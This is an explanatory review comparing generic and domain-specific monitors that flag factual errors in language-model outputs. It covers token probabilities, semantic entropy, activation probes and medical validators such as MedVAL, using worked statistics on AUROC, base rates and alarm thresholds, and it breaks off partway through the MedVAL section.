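# Generic and domain-specific error monitors for deployed language models

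## What an error monitor does and how it is scored

An error monitor scores each output of a language model, or each part of an output, by how likely it is to be wrong. Organisations that deploy these models want such a score because the models write equally fluently whether or not the content is right. Generic monitors are designed for any subject, while domain-specific monitors are trained on one field's errors or check outputs against that field's records, rules or tests.

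Suppose a hospital gives all its staff the same assistant. A nurse asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a child who weighs 14 kilograms, a lawyer asks for a court decision on a supplier's liability, and a programmer asks for a function that merges duplicate patient records. Any of the three answers could be wrong, and the obvious ways to check them are different. A drug reference would expose a bad dose. A database of judgments would show whether the court decision exists, though somebody would still have to read it to see whether it supports the lawyer's point. The code can be run against tests. The model's own uncertainty could also be a warning sign for all three answers. The model may have given low probability to the words it wrote, or it may give a different answer when asked again. Much of the argument over generic and domain-specific monitors is about how well this uncertainty reveals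 errors across domains.

### From a score to an action

A monitor's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and an action to go with it. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes how this works in a commercial product. The customer supplies a reference text, and the check scores each response on how well that text supports it and on whether it answers the question. If the customer sets both thresholds to 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either measure. (High scores are good here, but in most research a high score means a likely error.) Another setting lets the response through and only reports the detection. An operator could also send flagged answers to a person, as a hospital would presumably want for answers about doses.

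A monitor can also trigger action in the middle of an answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) stopped a model as soon as the score of any token (a word or piece of a word) passed the threshold, and had it reply that it did not know. The remaining answers were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing the number of false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

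The score can come from inside or outside the answering model. Self-error signals come from inside. They include token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers to one question spread over different meanings. They also include the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most of these signals take little work to compute, and a probe can run while the model writes. Outside checks compare the output with something else, such as a supplied document, search results, a drug table, a test suite, or the judgment of a second model. They can catch errors that the model's own signals miss, but they take more work. As Obeso and colleagues point out, a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches.

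Whether a monitor uses a self-error signal is a separate question from whether it is generic. The AWS check works on any subject for which the customer has a document, but it is an outside check and doesn't use a self-error signal. A probe trained only on wrong medical answers does use one, but is domain-specific.

### What "generic" can mean

People use "generic" for three rather different kinds of monitor.

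Some signals, such as token probabilities and semantic entropy, need no training. They are available for questions on any subject without first collecting labelled errors, but an operator still needs data to choose a threshold.

The case for calling other monitors general is that they were trained on deliberately broad text. *HAD* (2025) presents detection models based on a taxonomy of 11 kinds of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content presented as fact. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes partly on long answers about many topics, including biographies, citations and court cases.

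Some monitors are trained on one convenient subject and then used everywhere. The subject is usually convenient because it is easy to label, as a program can check the answers to trivia questions and mathematics problems. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on mathematics alone, tested it on programming problems, and in light of the results called for training data that covers more kinds of error. Even a change of format can make a monitor perform worse. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short trivia answers did much worse on long text than probes trained on long text, however many trivia examples the researchers added.

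A vendor could honestly call any of these monitors generic, but each needs different evidence to support the label, and the monitor trained on one subject needs the most.

### What counts as an error

A monitor also needs a definition of "wrong", and the definitions conflict. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates text that conflicts with facts about the world from text that is unfaithful to the model's input. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a supplied document says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but contradicts the document, so a fact-checker should pass it and a check against the document should flag it.

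Faulty reasoning is a separate problem. The assistant might get the child's weight and the dose per kilogram right but multiply them incorrectly. A monitor that looks for invented names, dates or citations would probably miss this error because the answer contains none.

Omissions are harder still, because a monitor that scores only the words on the page has nothing to score when a sentence is missing. If a summary of a patient's record leaves out an allergy, every sentence in it may be true and well supported. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors compare 450 machine-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), while the notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences that mattered clinically (3.45%).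 The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and they found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions. In a much smaller study, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the ten physicians complained of missing information more often than of hallucinations.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Two numbers describe a monitor at a given threshold: recall, the share of real errors it flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs it flags. Neither means much alone. For example, a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested several off-the-shelf detectors on coding agents' answers, and one of them, MiniCheck-7B, had 100% recall, but only half of its flags were right. A monitor that flagged every answer would get the same result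 on a test set where half the answers are wrong.

Lowering the alarm threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. The AUROC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random wrong output above a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Researchers like it because it lets them compare monitors without picking a threshold. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, uses it as the primary metric.

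An operator has to pick a threshold, though, and AUROC doesn't help with that because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk then falls below any sensible cut-off for advanced surgery. They conclude that no value of AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful".

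The same thing happens with real detectors. *REALIS* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, includes one with an AUROC of 0.81 that caught only 12% of the generated images at the default threshold, because it gave nearly every image a low score. A different threshold may be enough to fix that. The problem is worse when a monitor ranks well on average but badly among the highest scores, which are the ones that trigger alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction, a different target from factual error, though the same statistics apply. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it missed all 38 cases it should have caught.

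The best threshold for flagging an output depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that catching an error has a benefit B, that a false alarm does harm C, and that the monitor gives an output a probability p of being wrong. Flagging is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when p is above C / (B + C). For the tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour operated on. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service system in which a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. At those costs, it is worth flagging any output with more than about a 0.8% chance of being wrong.

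The formula works only if p is a real probability, and calibration measures whether it is. When a well-calibrated monitor gives outputs a 30% chance of error, about 30% of them are wrong. A monitor can rank outputs well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse.

### The same monitor at two base rates

The person who receives the alarms cares about precision, the probability that an alarm is right. Precision depends on recall and the false-alarm rate, and also on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong.

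This example uses a monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, roughly what the best probes of Obeso and colleagues achieved on long text. The monitor checks 1,000 claims in a domain where 20% of claims are wrong and 1,000 in a domain where 2% are.

| | 20% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 140 | 14 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 6 |
| Correct claims | 800 | 980 |
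| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 64% | 12.5% |

The monitor has the same recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC in both columns. Yet nearly two alarms in three are right in one domain, while in the other a reviewer has to open eight flagged claims to find one error. To restore 64% precision at the lower base rate without losing recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

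Low base rates occur in practice. Asgari and colleagues measured a rate of 1.47% in clinical notes, at which fewer than one alarm in ten would be right. The rate also depends on which model is answering. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* tested five models on the same medical topic and found factual errors in none of GPT-5.4 Thinking's 24 answers and in nine of DeepSeek-V3.2's. These figures are rough because each model gave only 24 answers. A hospital that upgrades its assistant may find that its monitor has become a nuisance, because when the assistant makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms is false.

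The precision a monitor needs depends on what its alarms trigger. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied flags that make a model rethink a step in its reasoning. A false flag can make the model abandon a correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, flags had to be right about 59% of the time before active rethinking did more good than harm. The monitor in the table would barely exceed that threshold at a 20% base rate and would do more harm than good at 2%.

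When a monitor sends its alarms to people, they may stop reading them. Hospitals have long had this problem with automatic warnings in prescribing software. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable. But overriding can become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns, and clinicians then dismiss valid warnings too.

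A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks. By the same arithmetic, a 10% rate per claim would produce at least one false alarm on 88% of fully correct answers that contain 20 claims. The true figure would differ because claims in one answer are not independent, but comparing two monitors still requires knowing which unit each rate uses.

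### How a new domain can differ

Only the base rate varied in the table. Moving a monitor from trivia to medicine, or from medicine to contract law, can change other things too. Statisticians use the term "dataset shift" for any mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use, and the remedy depends on the kind of shift.

The mildest shift is a change in base rate alone, where errors look the same as before but are more or less common. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain that Bayes' rule can correct the probabilities without retraining if the new base rate is known. Suppose a calibrated monitor gives a claim a 50% chance of being wrong in a domain where 20% of claims are wrong. In a domain where 2% are wrong, the same evidence implies only about a 7.5% chance. The correction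 restores calibration, but it does not make the monitor better at distinguishing correct claims from wrong ones.

The inputs can also change. A monitor tuned on short answers about celebrities may be used on long paragraphs full of drug names or statute numbers. If the relationship between the monitor's inputs and the chance of error stays the same, which Dockès and colleagues call covariate shift, a flexible monitor with broad enough training may still work. But that relationship may not hold. For instance, correct but unfamiliar text might get higher scores, which would raise the false-alarm rate. If that rate doubled to 20% in the domain where 2% of claims are wrong, only one alarm in 15 would be right. An increase of that size is realistic. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates between 18.7% and 20%.

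The worst kind of shift is a change in what counts as an error. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes shifts in which the relationship between the input and the correct label changes in an unknown way, and rates them as generally hard to adapt to. Language models often face such shifts because errors vary by field. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) gives examples such as wrong drug interactions in medicine, plausible but false figures in finance and misused programming interfaces in code. The standard can also change within one product. The AWS check has two versions, and the stricter one marks a response down for any reasonable inference that the source does not state, while the other allows for reasoning. The same response can therefore get two different scores, and AWS tells customers who switch versions to test their thresholds again on their own data. The hospital's lawyer may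 want a sensible inference from a judgment, but in a clinical note, a diagnosis that the doctor never made is an error even if it happens to be correct.

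## The case for one generic self-error signal

The same model may write clinical notes and legal summaries, which have different standards of correctness. If its computation or answers change measurably when it has little basis for what it writes, a generic monitor could use that single signal to detect a wrong dose, an invented court judgment or a misused function in code. Nobody would have to list the ways answers go wrong in each field. The signal would also be available for requests nobody foresaw, such as a hospital catering manager asking how long cooked rice keeps.

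Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a monitor trained on labelled errors works only if future errors resemble the labelled ones, and in new situations they often don't. People also can't label errors that they fail to recognise. A monitor that needs no labels avoids both problems. Generic signals also require little extra computation. Token probabilities are already available when the model finishes writing, and a probe, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out, reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

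Few signals have all of these advantages. Some need no extra computation, but others require ten extra answers to every question, and probes still need labelled errors.

### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which becomes a sum in logarithms:

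log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token *i* | question, earlier tokens)

Extra tokens lower the sum of the log-probabilities, so a long answer looks less probable than a short one regardless of its content. Researchers therefore usually divide the sum by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of minus that average. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.2. Lowering the last probability to 0.1 raises the perplexity to about 2.4.

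Averaging over a long answer can hide one doubtful word, so Obeso and colleagues scored each name, date or citation by its least probable token. They also tried token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the candidates for the next token.

But a low probability may mean either that the model has little basis for choosing between two facts or that it has several ways to phrase one fact. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of France's capital, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability even though they are the same answer.

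### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy takes the wording out of the calculation. The monitor puts the same question to the model several times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can vary. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, the semantic entropy is

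H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

This "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues also define a version that weights each answer by its token probabilities, and it performs about equally well.

One of their examples of an unstable answer concerns the cancer drug sotorasib, whose target is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose a model answers five times. Three answers name KRAS G12C, one names the similar KRAS G12D, and one names some other protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

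H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 ≈ 0.95 nats

If five answers all have different meanings, their semantic entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), which is the maximum for five answers. If all five have the same meaning, the entropy is 0, even if they all wrongly name KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy measures agreement, so it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

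The score also applies to the question more than to any one answer. In the 3-1-1 case, the user will most likely receive the correct answer, but it will have the same score of 0.95 as the two wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and sampled ten answers per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. This is good evidence for the generic position, since semantic entropy beat the classifier without any training and its results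 varied little between model families. However, the models (LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral) are old.

Clustering requires judging whether two answers mean the same thing. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering step treated these as different answers and so reported uncertainty where there was none. A clinical monitor would have to decide whether "twice daily" and "every 12 hours" are the same answer, so even a generic signal may need some knowledge of the field.

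Long text is harder still, because two versions of a paragraph can differ without any uncertainty about the facts. A model rewriting a paragraph of biography, for example, may turn from the person's family to their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, but it takes much more computation. Even for short answers, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers make 45 pairs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids these comparisons by using a probe that predicts the semantic entropy from a single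 answer's hidden states.

### The probability of "true"

A model can also grade its own answer. In the method called P(True), the monitor samples several answers, shows them to the model with the answer under test, and prompts it to label that answer (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to (a). This is more informative than the label alone, because two answers labeled "true" may have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, even with up to 20 examples with known answers in the prompt. It seemed to improve with model size, so it may do better in larger models than this figure suggests.

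Obeso and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which they quoted a sentence from the model's own answer and asked the model whether that sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no. For two Llama models, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long text. Training the models for this task barely helped.

The crudest generic error signal is the confidence a model states when asked, in words or as a percentage. *OpenHalDet* reports that on Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence had an overall AUROC of 0.58, while comparing repeated answers reached 0.68 to 0.69.

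### Linear probes

A probe bypasses the model's words. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers collect hidden states from right and wrong answers, then fit w and b so that wrong answers get high scores. The language model stays unchanged. An even simpler method sets w to the difference between the average hidden states of the right and wrong answers.

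*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts the usual requirement for training a probe at only tens to hundreds of labelled examples. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which an organisation that rents a model through an interface may not have. Such an organisation might be limited to repeated answers and stated confidence, plus token probabilities if the provider reveals them.

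### How the signals compare across tasks

*OpenHalDet* compared the signals on the same answers to 17 datasets. These are its AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on six kinds of task.

| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Own true/false judgment | Stated confidence | Trained probe (SAPLMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
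| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tool use by agents | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

Every signal is available for every task, as proponents of a generic signal say, but its usefulness varies widely. Perplexity detects bad tool calls fairly well but bad code poorly, and no signal works well on summaries. The probe leads in every row, but it had an unfair advantage because *OpenHalDet* split each dataset into training and test parts, which let the probe learn from labelled examples of the same task. Its column therefore shows how well several specialised probes perform. Even then, the probe's lead depends on the model. On multilingual questions with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity scored 0.79 and the same kind of probe scored 0.68.

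The low figures for semantic entropy are hard to reconcile with Farquhar and colleagues' 0.790. *OpenHalDet* sampled five answers instead of ten and used newer models. The method also suits some tasks better than others, since two good summaries of one article can differ in meaning. In mathematics, its performance probably depends heavily on whether the monitor compares whole solutions or only final answers. Obeso and colleagues extracted the final answers first, and semantic entropy scored 0.79 to 0.85 on a set of competition problems. So even an untrained signal needs some adjustment to the task.

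### A probe trained on broad text

Obeso and colleagues came closest to a single trained monitor for many subjects. They needed long answers full of checkable details, so they began with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts for factual answers. They then built LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. For most of it, they used a language model to generate 1,000 narrow topics in law, medicine, science, engineering, history, geography and the arts, and 20 questions on each. The rest was 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about landmark American court cases.

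Five open models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out each "entity" in the answers (a name, date, quantity, citation or similar detail), searched the web for evidence, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. Together with some trivia questions, the dataset had about 25,000 labelled answers.

The probe uses the formula above on every token, reading the hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training it raises a difficulty, because the labels cover whole entities while the actual mistake may be one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and it makes little sense to penalise the probe for giving "born" a low score. The researchers therefore combined two penalties:

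Loss = (1 − ω) Σ over tokens [weight × BCE(label, p)] + ω Σ over entities [BCE(label, highest p in the entity)]

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the standard penalty for a wrong probability. It is −ln p for a hallucinated item and −ln(1 − p) for a correct one. Suppose the three tokens of a hallucinated entity get scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. In the first term, their penalties add up to about 4.0 before weighting, mostly because of the first two tokens. The second term, which the researchers call the span-max loss, uses only the highest score, 0.9, and gives a penalty of about 0.1. If the entity is correct, the same score gives a penalty of 2.3, so all the entity's tokens must score low to keep the penalty small. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe shifts from learning from every token to concentrating on the highest-scoring token in each entity. The first term weights tokens inside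 entities ten times as much as others because most text contains no entity.

A second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers, which the researchers trained together with the probe. The adapters make errors easier to detect, but they also change the model. With the default settings used for the main results, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B's answers won only 34% of comparisons with the original model's. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's next-token probabilities raised the win rate to 53%, roughly even, and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

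The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers, as in training) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, new dataset) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers, as in training) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (competition problems, new dataset) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

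On HealthBench, at a 10% false-alarm rate, semantic entropy caught 26% of the hallucinated entities, the linear probe 65% and the probe with adapters 71%. The gap is large, but semantic entropy was not tested in its strongest form. For long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before an entity, had the model continue it ten times and clustered the continuations. Farquhar and colleagues had instead turned claims into questions, because regenerated text tends to drift to other facts. Cutting the text right before the entity should reduce that drift but may not remove it. On MATH with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy (0.852) slightly beat the linear probe (0.845). The TriviaQA scores overstate how well every method performs, because the test kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

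### How good the labels were

All the scores on long text depend on the automatic labels, which Obeso and colleagues audited. They rephrased Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors in them and ran their labelling procedure. It found 729 (80.6%) of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. On real model outputs, a human annotator agreed with the labels for 84% of a sample of 50.

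At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, the labeller would catch about 161 of them and also flag about 126 of the 800 correct ones, so 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would be mistakes. The true share could be higher or lower, because planted errors in encyclopedic text differ from a model's natural ones. The same procedure labelled both the training answers and the long test answers, so reproducing the labeller's mistakes raises the probe's score. Since details that the labeller could not verify counted as hallucinated, the probe may partly have learned to predict which facts are too obscure for a web search to confirm. That would still be useful to a reviewer, but it isn't quite the same as detecting errors.

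### How new the medical test was

The HealthBench result does not show that a generic monitor works in a field it was never trained on, because the training topics included medicine and biology. The researchers kept HealthBench itself out of training, but one training topic was how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and the same search procedure labeled both the training answers and the long test answers. It is therefore unsurprising that the probes scored about as well on HealthBench as on LongFact. A hospital could fairly conclude that a probe trained on broad text, including medical text, works on new medical questions, but not that the same probe would work on a subject missing from the training prompts.

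MATH is a better test of the larger claim. The training set contained no mathematical solutions labelled right or wrong, and the MATH labels came from comparing final answers with known ones. A probe trained to spot invented names and dates still reached 0.86 on MATH. Length may explain part of that result, because each solution was given the score of its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the probe had learned only what fabricated citations look like.

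*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* studies probes for other properties, such as whether a reply is harmful or follows the user's instructions, and its main finding is in its title. If factual errors behave the same way, a probe meant to detect them in any subject needs training text from very many subjects. That would bring back part of the list that the generic approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

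Obeso and colleagues consider their monitor's recall too low for production, at about 70% with a 10% false-alarm rate. Their refusal experiment also lost correct answers, which is another obstacle. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B answered about 21 of every 100 questions correctly and 55 wrongly on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, and declined the rest. When the probe could stop an answer, just under ten correct and ten wrong answers remained. A hospital might accept that loss for questions about drug doses, but probably not for an assistant that staff use all day.

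### Predicting an error before the answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested a purer form of the generic idea in *No Answer Needed*. Their probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything, and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. An operator could use this prediction to send a question straight to a person or a stronger model.

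They trained the probe only on trivia, with the difference-of-averages recipe, for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with a classifier given only an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The comparison matters because some questions are obviously hard, and a probe might detect only that. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the six models.

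| Test questions | Probe on the model's hidden states | Classifier on the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries in which cities lie | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

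On trivia, the question's text alone was usually a better predictor than the probe. On most other subjects, the text lost much of its predictive power while the probe kept most of its own, which suggests that the hidden states hold information about the model's competence that is absent from the question's wording. The probe gave robust results with about 160 examples, and with 2,560 it did as well as with the full set of nearly 50,000. Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions unprompted, and those questions had the lowest probe scores. The researchers therefore suggest that the probe measures something like confidence.

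The probe performed close to chance on word problems, and training it on more trivia didn't help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may depend on separate internal signals. But the probe did well on simple sums, so arithmetic alone can't explain the failure. Timing could explain it at least as well. When a question asks for a birth year, the model either has the relevant knowledge or lacks it by the time it has read the question. In a word problem, the model may make a mistake in the fourth step, long after the probe has taken its reading. Obeso and colleagues' probe read solutions as the model wrote them and succeeded on MATH, which fits this explanation. But the two studies used different probes and problems, so comparing them can't show whether timing caused the failure.

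None of these test sets comes from a professional field, either. Birth years and city locations are much closer to trivia than drug interactions or court holdings are, and probes have transferred less well between more distant subjects.

### Newer probes and production use

The most direct successor to Obeso and colleagues' work is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. It uses the LongFact++ prompts with Google's Gemma-3-12B and two probes. One finds each checkable claim in the text, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model can keep, retract or correct it.

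The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims. The researchers then tested the whole system as it would be deployed, with the first probe identifying the claims and on a model that had been trained further. At a fixed threshold, about 85% of the alarms were correct, but the system caught only 56% of the false claims. As in the earlier work, one procedure produced both the training and test labels, here using Gemini 2.5 Pro with search as the judge.

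An average answer contained more than 60 checkable claims. The researchers put the cost of scoring the model's corrections during training at about $3,800 with probes and $344,000 with the search-equipped judge, about 90 times as much. They also found that probes chose between possible corrections considerably better than Gemma did when asked to rate them itself. This supports a central part of the case for a generic signal, that a model's hidden states can contain usable evidence about its errors that is missing from its own ratings.

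Other work is less encouraging. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with the confidence of the model's output in seven models. Output confidence outperformed the probes in every model above 410 million parameters, by up to 0.157 AUROC. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and included the older GPT-2 and Pythia families, so this doesn't overturn the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Roy and colleagues think probes are most useful for flagging risky questions before the model answers, when there is no output to measure. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue more broadly that much of the apparent progress in detecting hallucinations from internal states is an artifact of the benchmarks.

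Probes run in production, but the documented cases monitor for misuse, meaning attempts to get harmful help from a model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* describes such monitors as already deployed, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also treats activation probes as safety monitors that need little compute. Some of the engineering experience should carry over to error monitoring. For example, servers process requests in varying batches and at varying numerical precision, which slightly alters the activations, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that this noise did not harm probes that read the prompt.

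vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, offers HaluGate, a detector of factual errors for production use. HaluGate is a separate classifier that doesn't read the answering model's signals, so it adds a delay of about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of reference text and 365 with 16,000. vLLM first screens out creative, coding and opinion requests to save time and to avoid needless warnings about unsupported claims in, for example, poems. A probe would avoid most of the delay, but its operator would still have to decide which requests need a factual check.

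The success of misuse probes is weaker evidence that probes can detect errors. A request for help with a weapon has a recognisable subject that a probe can learn to detect from the text. But a wrong dose and a right one may differ by a single digit, and a probe can distinguish them only if the model's activations reflect which is correct.

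## The case for domain-specific monitors, and the example of medicine

Supporters of domain-specific monitors argue that a wrong dose may leave no trace in a model's activations, but checking it against a drug table will still reveal the error. Experts in a field decide what counts as an error and how serious it is, they have evidence that the model never had, and they can label the mistakes that matter.

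An operator needs to know how serious an error would be as well as how probable it is, because the best alarm threshold depends on the harm a missed error would do. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a machine-written summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, "severe" when it was moderate. A generic monitor could at best report a high chance that the adjective was wrong, and it might give the same score to a wrong ward number. A cardiologist would recognize that the wrong adjective could lead to the wrong treatment.

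Outside evidence matters most when the model has good reason to be confident. Suppose the assistant recommends the textbook dose of penicillin for a child's infection. It gives the same answer each time it is asked, and the dose is right for most children, but this child's record lists a penicillin allergy. If the model never received the record, measuring its uncertainty won't reveal the error.

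The main expense of a domain-specific monitor is expert labelling. For *VeriFact* (2025), Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements about hospital patients, with three clinicians on each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. Few hospitals could repeat that for every kind of document their assistant writes.

### Training a validator without expert labels

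*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia et al., 2025) presents MedVAL, a method that trains a language model to compare a medical text with its source and grade the risk of any discrepancy. Doctors defined the grades but labelled none of the training examples, which avoided most of the cost of expert labelling.

| Risk level | Errors at this level | What should happen |
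|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | None that matters clinically | No expert review needed |
| 2 (low) | Subtle, unlikely to affect a decision | Review optional |
| 3 (moderate) | Could plausibly affect a decision | Expert must review |
| 4 (high) | Could lead to an unsafe decision | Expert must rewrite |

GPT-4o both generates and checks the training data. As the generator, it summarizes a source, such as the findings of a chest X-ray, then writes a second summary with errors at a randomly chosen risk level. As the validator, it grades each summary against the source. The researchers keep an example only if the validator's grades roughly match the errors they asked the generator to make.

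They measure the match with a score. The four risk levels become the numbers 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If δ is the requested level, a is the validator's grade for the clean text and b is its grade for the damaged one, then

score = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

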